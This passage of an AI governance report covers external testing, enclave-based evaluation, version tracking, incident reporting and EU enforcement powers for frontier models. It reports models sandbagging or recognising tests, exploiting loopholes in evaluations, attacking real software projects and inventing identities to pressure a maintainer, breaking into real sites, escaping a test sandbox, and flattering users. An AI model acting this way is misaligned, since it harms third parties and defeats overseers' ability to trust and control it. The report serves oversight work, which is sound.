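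Models also increasingly show signs of recognising tests. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found clear signs of this in 22.1 per cent of samples from GPT-5.5, against 17.3 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.4. A model that recognises a test might fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. To check for this, Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that a high score could lead to restrictions on it. The model still answered at least 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly, which is reassuring only about those questions.

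Tests can also exaggerate what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had exploited loopholes in some of the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Inspectors would have to read the records of successful attempts before accusing anyone.

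Negotiators should therefore write the rule around a test that an inspector can run, such as whether the model takes over a small company's network in at least one of 30 attempts, with 100 million tokens each and an agreed set of tools. No inspector could ever confirm that a model is unable to take over such a network. The agency would have to raise the token budget as computing got cheaper, or the test would gradually fall behind what attackers can afford.

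### Where the test takes place

Most outside testers work through a remote interface. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can switch off safeguards for the testers' accounts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside testers up to three weeks of access to versions of GPT-5 without filters or training to refuse. It also offered not to keep records of their questions where technically possible.

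The agency would have to trust the developer's promise not to misuse the test questions, because they reach the developer's servers in readable form. If the questions ended up in training data, the next model might have memorised the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. A dishonest developer could also answer the questions with a different model from the one being tested.

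Inspectors could review documents, hold interviews and work directly on the weights in a supervised room at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues list precautions routine in other industries, such as escorts, accounts that expire automatically, a log of every file opened and a ban on wireless connections. These protect the developer much better than they protect the inspectors, who would be working on the developer's machines while its staff watched what they looked at.

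A sealed computing environment can protect both sides. It depends on a secure enclave, a feature of some processors that encrypts everything in memory with a key that exists only while the enclave is running. Even the owner of the server cannot read the contents. In the scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, a test works as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but otherwise has no more control than the other side.
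2. Both sides ask for a signed hash of the enclave's software and check that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs them. The inspectors send in their questions and the code that scores the answers.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It may black out secret parts if the software confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
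5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Testing in a sealed environment suits a fixed set of questions better than an open-ended investigation. An inspector who wants to follow up on something odd needs the developer to approve the new code, which slows the work and reveals what the inspector has noticed. A test like The Last Ones would also require the whole simulated network to run inside the sealed environment.

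### Trials of sealed testing

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, first tried the method in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five biology questions, so neither side risked much.

In the 2026 trial, both sides had real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights it does not publish. AVERI tested it with questions from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues report that the system worked, but give no scores for the model.

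The trial did not fully meet its own standard. Gemini used some of Google's private code, and rewriting it with public software would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to a test in which it could not check everything that ran. Outsiders could not rebuild every layer of the enclave's software to confirm its hash, and Google's own service signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

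An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip's maker do not work together against them. In this trial, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. An agency would need to use servers run by a company other than the model's owner, and rival states might not trust any existing chip maker. For such cases, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that the states verify together and use only for confidential checks.

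The test also ran on a single H100, while the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues plan to seal a whole cluster next. They estimate that encryption slows computing by less than 5 per cent, and consider legal agreements and code review the bigger obstacle.

### Accidents during testing

Testing a model without its safeguards can be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 hacking evaluation in which AISI ran seven models on simulated networks 122 times. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and allowed internet access, so that the models could download tools as a real attacker would. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations.

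Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about a fifth of all runs with that model. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained it within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

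In some runs, AISI's faulty instructions made the task seem impossible within the permitted limits. AISI also had not told the models how they could use the internet, and nobody was watching the runs live. It has since introduced live monitoring and stricter limits on internet access.

A similar accident happened at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and other developers. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but had misconfigured the system. A target's made-up name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site.

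An international agency would run many such tests on the models most likely to cause harm, so it should test them in isolated networks by default, even though this would make some tests less realistic. In simulations that AISI reported in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than the company's earlier models did.

### Fixing which weights the inspectors tested

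A test result is of little use if nobody knows exactly which model was tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated industrial system in three of ten attempts. No model had done this before, including the earlier version that AISI tested under the same name.

A cryptographic hash of the model's weights identifies the version that was tested. The inspectors' software records the hash with the test result, and the agency can later check any file the developer presents against it. The GPT-5.5 system card describes the version AISI tested only as "representative". A published hash would have let others check whether it was the version OpenAI released.

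A mismatch proves much less, because the hash changes whether the developer has made a trivial correction or trained the model in hacking for a month. Developers also often compress a model by rounding its weights, which changes the hash but leaves most of the behaviour intact. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes an enclave that makes the compressed copy itself and hashes both files, so that an auditor can test the copy and link the result to the full model. This proves where the copy came from, but not that the two behave alike, so the full model might pass The Last Ones even if the compressed copy narrowly failed it.

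The agency also cannot tell from the hash which model the public is using. The developer could show the agency the right file and serve customers from another one. To rule this out, the agency would need signed records from the servers, or it could re-run a sample of customers' requests on the tested weights.

Even if a service runs the same weights that inspectors tested, it may have different tools or weaker filters. For example, AISI's testers needed six hours to find a method that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. To detect such changes, the international agency could hash a full list of the service's settings together with the weights. That hash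 would change often, so the agency would also need rules for repeating tests after release.

### Should deep access be compulsory?

The European Union has a legal right to evaluate models, but outside testers elsewhere mostly depend on the access developers choose to offer. Supporters of compulsory access argue that a developer should not decide how closely others examine it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more information is not enough, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

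METR obtained unusually deep access in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information, such as how they used the models themselves, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to begin operating on a small scale without human knowledge. It could hardly have established this through a public interface. However, the companies gave this access voluntarily, and a company with something to hide might not do so.

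Developers' main objection to outside access is the risk of theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, lists ways such access could go wrong. Someone could steal the weights, work out how to rebuild the model, tamper with it, or keep using a login after the test ends. Testers who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Even word probabilities are sensitive, since researchers have used them to work out details of a model's internal structure. The study does not consider access by government regulators. An international agency would probably be a more attractive target for spies than a small testing company, because it would have access to every major developer's models.

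Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the weights on their own servers and still let testers measure internal activity, either through a restricted interface or on site. This is a good answer to the fear that inspectors will copy the weights, but it is less convincing on the risk that they will leak what they learn. For example, a reliable way around a developer's safeguards would be valuable to criminals and easy to send by email.

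The other objection is the burden on the developer. Company staff have to prepare special versions of the model, supervise visitors and answer questions, often in the busiest weeks before a release. A 20-day test could delay the release, or the developer might keep changing the model during the test, in which case the tested version would be out of date by the end. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a dedicated contact person. They also argue that the benefits may outweigh the burden, since companies already invite outside testers. That argument is weak, because those companies chose the testers, the dates and the depth of access.

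Their proposal to match access to risk is more persuasive. Inspectors would test only inputs and outputs after a minor update, could also fine-tune the model and see its word probabilities after a large jump in ability, and would get full internal access when a release decision depended on the result. An agency could reasonably insist on testing a version without safeguards in every case, since the weights can stay on the developer's servers and such testing was enough to reveal GPT-5.5's ability to take over a network. It would need deeper access mainly when a model failed a test that inspectors had expected it to pass.

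Apollo Research, which would itself benefit from wider access, also wants outside testers to get whatever access the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that the outside testers don't need it. This would keep costs down, because the company would already have built the tools. On its own, this rule would reward companies that examined their models less closely, so Apollo Research also asks for a minimum that includes access to the model's raw reasoning and internal activity, the ability to fine-tune it, and access to versions with fewer safeguards.

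## Following systems that change after they are approved

A test result covers one configuration of a model, and a popular service may change its configuration every few weeks while keeping the same name. An agency that had approved a service would need to find out when the configuration changed and decide whether the change required a new review.

### What can change under the same name

The most obvious change is a new set of weights. Developers also fine-tune existing weights, often to address a complaint, and this extra training can unintentionally alter other behaviour. Other changes leave the weights, and therefore their hash, unchanged. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation.

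More computing time per answer can have a large effect too. If a model solves a hard task in 10 per cent of attempts, giving it ten tries and using a program to pick out any correct solution raises the success rate to 65 per cent. A company can also connect several models as agents that divide up the work. An agent that would refuse to carry out a whole attack may perform one harmless-looking step of it, so testing each agent separately can miss what the group can do.

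| Change | What an outside tester may notice | What only the operator knows |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Different answers, speed or style | Which file replaced which |
| Fine-tuning | More or fewer refusals, or new skills, on the questions asked | The training examples and the purpose of the training |
| New standing instructions | A different tone or different rules | The exact wording, and which users get it |
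| New tools or data sources | Tools that the company advertises | Tools in private versions, and what they may do |
| More computing per answer | Slower or dearer answers | The token budget and the number of attempts |
| Combination with other agents | Very little | Which models take part and what they send each other |

Providers also test updates on a small share of their users, so a service may run several versions at once. If 1 per cent of accounts get a trial version at random, the agency would need about 300 accounts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

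### Ways of noticing a change

The simplest method is a version register. Whenever the combined hash of the weights and settings changes, the operator sends the agency the new hash, the date, the type of change and the tests it has run. This takes little work, and it would let the agency link a later incident to a particular version. But an operator can leave out a change, and some changes are unintended. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made its Claude models give worse answers. At its worst point, one fault affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's routine tests missed the problem, and users complained before the company had found the causes. A duty to report changes would not have exposed the problem sooner, because the company did not know that it had changed anything.

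The agency could therefore also run its own fixed set of tests every week and after each notice. It should use ordinary customer accounts, so that the operator can't easily give the inspectors special treatment, and keep some questions in reserve in case the others leak. To check for changes in the system's underlying abilities, inspectors would need the deeper access they had at the first review.

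A battery's scores vary by chance, so detecting a small change takes many answers. Suppose a service refused 90 per cent of a set of harmful requests last month. The agency needs about 1,800 answers from each month to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 87 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall to 89 per cent takes nearly 15,000 from each month.

Comparing whole answers can reveal changes that no particular score would pick up. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model it claimed to offer. If answers from the two sources are less alike than answers from the same source, the sources probably differ. The method needed about ten answers per prompt to detect most of the alterations they tried. Of the 31 commercial services they checked that offered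 Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

For a hosted model, the agency could compare current answers with those recorded at the time of its review. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was harmful. Such differences are easy to misread. The first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, reported that GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version usually answered "prime" and the June version usually answered "not prime", so the fall in accuracy reflected a change in the model's usual answer and was not evidence that it had got worse at mathematics.

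An agency could settle many such questions from operator logs, since these can record which version answered each request, and with which instructions and tools. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The agency would want the operator to hash the logs as it writes them. Nobody keeps central logs for open-weight models that people run themselves.

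User complaints can supplement other monitoring at little expense. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company's tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. After users complained, OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Complaints work best for faults that annoy people. They are unlikely to reveal that a model gives useful help with weapons, because the users who receive that help have no reason to complain.

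### Rare failures and private conversations

Suppose an update causes a harmful behaviour once in every 100,000 answers. By the formula for random inspections, the agency needs n random answers, where:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000

That gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would produce about 1,000 harmful ones in that time. If the behaviour already existed and the update doubled its rate, the agency would need far more data, about 2.4 million answers from each version, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

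Generating 300,000 answers at one cent each costs only $3,000, but how often a behaviour appears depends on what people ask. A behaviour that appears once in 100,000 real conversations, perhaps only after hours of talk with a distressed teenager, may never appear in answers to an inspector's prompts. Measuring the real rate requires sampling real conversations.

Those conversations contain medical worries, legal problems, business plans and details about people who never used the service. Removing names does not guarantee anonymity, because someone's job, town and illness may be enough to identify them. Few users would expect officials of an international agency to read their messages, and in some countries they would have good reason to fear it. Companies also restrict their own staff's access to conversations. Anthropic reported that its privacy controls limited which conversations its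 engineers could examine while they looked for the 2025 faults.

Under aggregate reporting, the conversations stay with the operator. Software on its servers sorts them into agreed categories, and the agency receives only the totals. OpenAI published a figure of this kind in October 2025, estimating that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Anthropic's 2024 system Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations and group similar ones. It shows analysts only the groups that include enough different users.

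Rules that hide small groups can also hide rare harms. If the operator reported only totals of ten or more, the roughly three harmful answers in a sample of 300,000 would disappear. The software should therefore count all traffic, which would bring the day's total to about 1,000 harmful answers. But if the classifier wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it adds 10,000 false cases a day. A doubling of the real cases would then raise the total only from 11,000 to 12,000. The agency would need to know the error rate well and check that an update had not changed it. It could do both by sending prepared conversations through the operator's counting software and by having a sealed computer recount a random sample of the hashed logs.

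### When a change needs a new review

European law has two tests. The one for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, is whether a change is a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", the check that a system meets the AI Act's requirements, and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's purpose. After a substantial change, the provider has to repeat the assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

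This test has little effect yet. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the start of many high-risk obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The rules will generally apply to systems already on the market when they start only if the design later changes significantly, so providers will have a reason to describe changes as small.

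General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, fall under a different test. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on the duties of a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. The European Commission presumes this when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for the rest, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

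The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP for the model in the earlier examples, which took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A company with 1,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach it. Fine-tuning the model on eight H100s for a day would use less than a thirty-thousandth of that compute, but could be enough to remove the model's safeguards. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. The test is a sensible way to spare small companies paperwork, but a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is.

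It also doesn't apply to the original developer. Any further training by that developer is part of the same model's life cycle and "never a new model", according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The developer's duties last as long as the model does, but no amount of extra training automatically starts a new review.

The EU's code of practice, which most leading Western developers have signed, partly fills this gap. Signatories must update their safety report to the Commission's AI Office when they have reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold, for instance because further training, new tools or more computing per answer have made the model more capable. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. These triggers track important changes much better than a compute threshold does, but their weakness is that the developer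 decides whether its own conclusions still hold.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes another approach to medical devices that contain AI. Since Congress authorised it in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve planned changes together with the device. The manufacturer submits a plan with three parts:

1. A description of each change it intends to make, such as retraining on scans from new hospitals.
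2. A protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the scores that the new version has to reach.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Changes outside the plan may need new approval.

This kind of plan suits frequent updates well if the device does one job. The manufacturer of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans can promise that no update will raise its error rate. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer can't list in advance everything that a round of training will change. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, would probably have passed under such a plan because nobody had thought to set a limit on flattery.

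Yet a regulator cannot fully review every update. A service that changes every two weeks has 26 versions a year. The EU's code treats 20 working days as an appropriate period for an evaluation. At that rate, reviewing every version would take 520 working days, about twice as many as there are in a year, and each version would be replaced before its review ended.

The FDA's method could still work for an AI agency if the plan set limits on test results as well as listing changes. The developer would run an agreed set of automatic tests on every update and could release the new version immediately if all the results stayed within the limits. A result outside the limits would trigger a full review. Certain changes would also trigger one regardless of the scores, such as adding a tool that lets the model act on other people's computers or increasing the token budget tenfold. The agency would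 repeat a random selection of the tests itself and conduct a full review every six months even if nothing had triggered one.

The limits should apply to the difference from the last version the agency fully reviewed. If each update may raise the rate of a harmful behaviour by 20 per cent over the previous version, ten updates can raise it sixfold without breaking the rule.

### Duties to report incidents

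Incident reports cover what the tests missed. Several duties already exist, and their deadlines vary a good deal.

| Rule | Who has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
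| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |

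The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems probably binds almost nobody yet, because the AI Act's definition of a high-risk system has been delayed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering the first three sections of the Act's chapter on these systems, and the definition is in one of them. The reporting duty is in a later chapter, so the delay did not formally postpone it.

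These deadlines generally start when the company learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, so a company that does little monitoring will have little to report. If a system is updated every two weeks, a 15-day deadline also means that the version that caused the harm may be out of use before the authorities learn of the incident. An agency should require operators to preserve that version, its settings and its logs immediately, even if the full report comes later.

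Few published figures show how well any of this works. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports there, will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. The European Commission does not appear to have published a count. The FDA, by contrast, receives more than two million reports a year on medical devices of all kinds and puts most of them in a public database. For AI in general, the best-known source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on news stories and recorded 233 incidents in 2024. It misses incidents that journalists don't hear about, and a rising total may reflect more harm or only more news coverage.

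The definitions also leave gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. California's Act mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so it probably would not have required a report. Any report it did require would have gone to California instead of Australia. An international agency could pass such reports to the country affected.

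### The alert channel between the United States and China

No treaty obliges governments to warn each other about AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, at talks in Manhattan, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented the proposal as a means of communication rather than a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls, the topic China most wanted to discuss, out of the talks.

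The US and China announced an agreement on 26 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. They would establish a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report.

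The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November produced less on this subject than his remarks had suggested. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention the alert channel. The main result on AI that Bessent described the next day was an agreement between the two presidents that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

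Two days before the summit, EconoTimes noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an AI agent run by a Chinese company accidentally broke into an American power company's network, a prompt call from Beijing might prevent retaliation, but only if the Americans believed it, and they would have no independent way to check the logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those.

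The channel also depends on each government knowing about incidents that involve its own country's models. China could not warn of an attack by criminals elsewhere who had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, because neither the government nor the developer would see how they used it. According to The Straits Times, Trump and Xi should next meet in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

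## Legal powers to demand information, suspend a system and impose penalties

An agency that learned of a dangerous incident would need legal power to act on it. In June 2026, a US government intervention took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States needs options between inaction and a shutdown. An international agency would need them too, because a regulator that can only shut systems down will probably hesitate to do so.

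The European Union has the most developed of these powers. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and the European Commission enforces those duties through its AI Office.

### The EU's powers in rising order

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers that took effect that day: to demand information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The 2026 amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems did not change this date, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) shows. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will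 probe and fine AI model providers*.

| Power | Trigger | What the Commission has to show | Time allowed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for documents | It needs information to check compliance | That the information is necessary | Set in each request | Probably none until it penalises a refusal |
| Compelled testing | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Its reasons for the test | Set in each decision | EU courts |
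| Order to reduce a risk | A test has raised concern | A "serious and substantiated concern" | Set in each order | EU courts |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | It considers the step necessary and appropriate | That the step is proportionate | Set in each order | EU courts |
| Fine | A breach, or refusal of information, access or an order | Intent or negligence | At least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings | EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or raise the fine |
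| Loss of licence | None, because providers need no licence | – | – | – |
| Emergency suspension | An urgent risk of serious damage | An apparent breach | Can take effect at once, with no maximum length | EU courts, usually after it has begun |

A provider has two months to challenge a binding decision in court. The decision stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

The Commission can demand documents even if it does not suspect a breach. It can ask for the technical records that the Act requires providers to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. Its request must state the purpose and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

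Compelled testing requires more justification. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office an alert. Under rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to get the model's weights and source code, access the servers that host it, and inspect and modify its state while they interact with it. They can get all the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers looked at. When it hires outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months.

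These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. As written, they allow much deeper access than most outside testers have obtained by asking.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before it can order a provider to reduce that risk, but the Article sets no such test for withdrawing the model, which is a more severe measure. EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect stronger evidence for a withdrawal. A treaty should state explicitly that withdrawal requires stronger evidence, because an international agency would not have decades of EU case law to rely on. The Commission can also accept a provider's promises to reduce a risk and make them binding, which is often faster than proving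 a case.

A fine can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which may not be enough to make it withdraw its main model. That maximum equals 11 days of the company's worldwide sales. If a quarter of those sales are in the EU, it equals 44 days of EU sales, so a company that expected to withdraw the model for longer than that might prefer to pay. The Commission could fine it again for continuing to refuse, but imposing each fine takes time.

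Before the Commission fines a provider, it has to show the provider the evidence, which may include other companies' secrets. To protect those secrets, it lets a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the full documents, on condition that they do not pass on the contents to the provider. An international agency could use the same arrangement.

The EU does not license general-purpose models, so it cannot stop one by revoking a licence. Licensing would reverse the burden of proof: the Commission currently needs a reason to stop a model, but a developer seeking a licence would have to show that the model was safe before releasing it. Officially, the United States has also rejected licensing. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary testing and ruled out its use as authority for compulsory licences. Yet ARI's *A Federal Framework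 for Governing Frontier AI* describes the government's interventions against new models that month as a "de facto" licensing scheme. Developers in that position need permission but do not know the criteria for getting it.

The Commission's rules on emergency suspension let it keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must make a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before the provider has had a full chance to answer. EU legislators wrote a similar power over online platforms into the law itself, but the power over AI models appears in procedural rules that the Commission adopted. A provider might therefore argue in court that the Commission had given itself more power than the AI Act allows.

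### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. They were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes as misleading. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers received them, but the Commission has not published a full list.

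Some of the questions concerned two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

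*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. According to Huxiu, this is because the Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. A model that breaks out during internal testing may therefore fall outside the rules. The Commission can argue otherwise, for example because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the compute threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before release. But an agency should not have to rely on such arguments. Its powers should begin when a large training run begins, since some of the most dangerous models may never go on sale.

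By early December, the Commission did not appear to have used these powers to compel a test, restrict a model or fine a provider. Four months is too short to judge them, particularly because the first step is to collect documents.

### Inspections and explanations under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission stronger investigative powers over online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy its records and seal rooms. They can also make staff explain how the company's algorithms work and how it handles data. Separately, the Commission can demand an explanation of an algorithm's design, logic and testing, or order access to the algorithm and its databases. These rules cover an AI chatbot only if it qualifies as such a service or is part of one, as Grok is part of the social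 network X.

Developers cannot fully explain how a large neural network works, but they can tell a regulator what they trained it to maximise, which data they used and what they recently changed. In January 2025, the European Commission asked X for internal documents on its recommendation system and recent changes to it, and ordered the company to preserve documents about future changes. An AI regulator would need a similar power to make developers keep old versions of their models.

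The Digital Services Act also allows larger penalties, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission can add up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day that a company ignores certain orders. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be up to €2.7 million a day. A daily penalty works better than a single fine for enforcing an order to hand over documents or withdraw a model, because the cost of refusing keeps rising.

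The process is still slow. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. A popular AI service might go through 50 versions in that time.

### Acting on companies directly

An international agency with powers like the Commission's would deal directly with developers. The main advantage is speed, since the agency could send a demand to a company without first persuading that company's government.

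The threat of an emergency order worked quickly against TikTok's rewards programme. In April 2024, the company launched an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. The Commission feared that the programme was addictive, especially for children, and announced on 22 April that it intended to suspend it. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later, whereas a full investigation might have taken years to achieve the same result. In August, the Commission made TikTok's promise not to bring the programme back in the EU legally binding.

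Regulators can struggle to collect fines from a company based abroad. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet for a search tool that it sells to police. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it about €95 million in total, which it has apparently not paid. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that EU law applies to it. Unlike TikTok, which had European users and revenue to lose, it had very little in Europe that the authorities could reach.

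The Commission can also rely on national courts to enforce its fines, because EU members have agreed to this by treaty. An international agency could not enforce its orders to companies without a similar promise from every host state, including the United States and China.

### Acting on states

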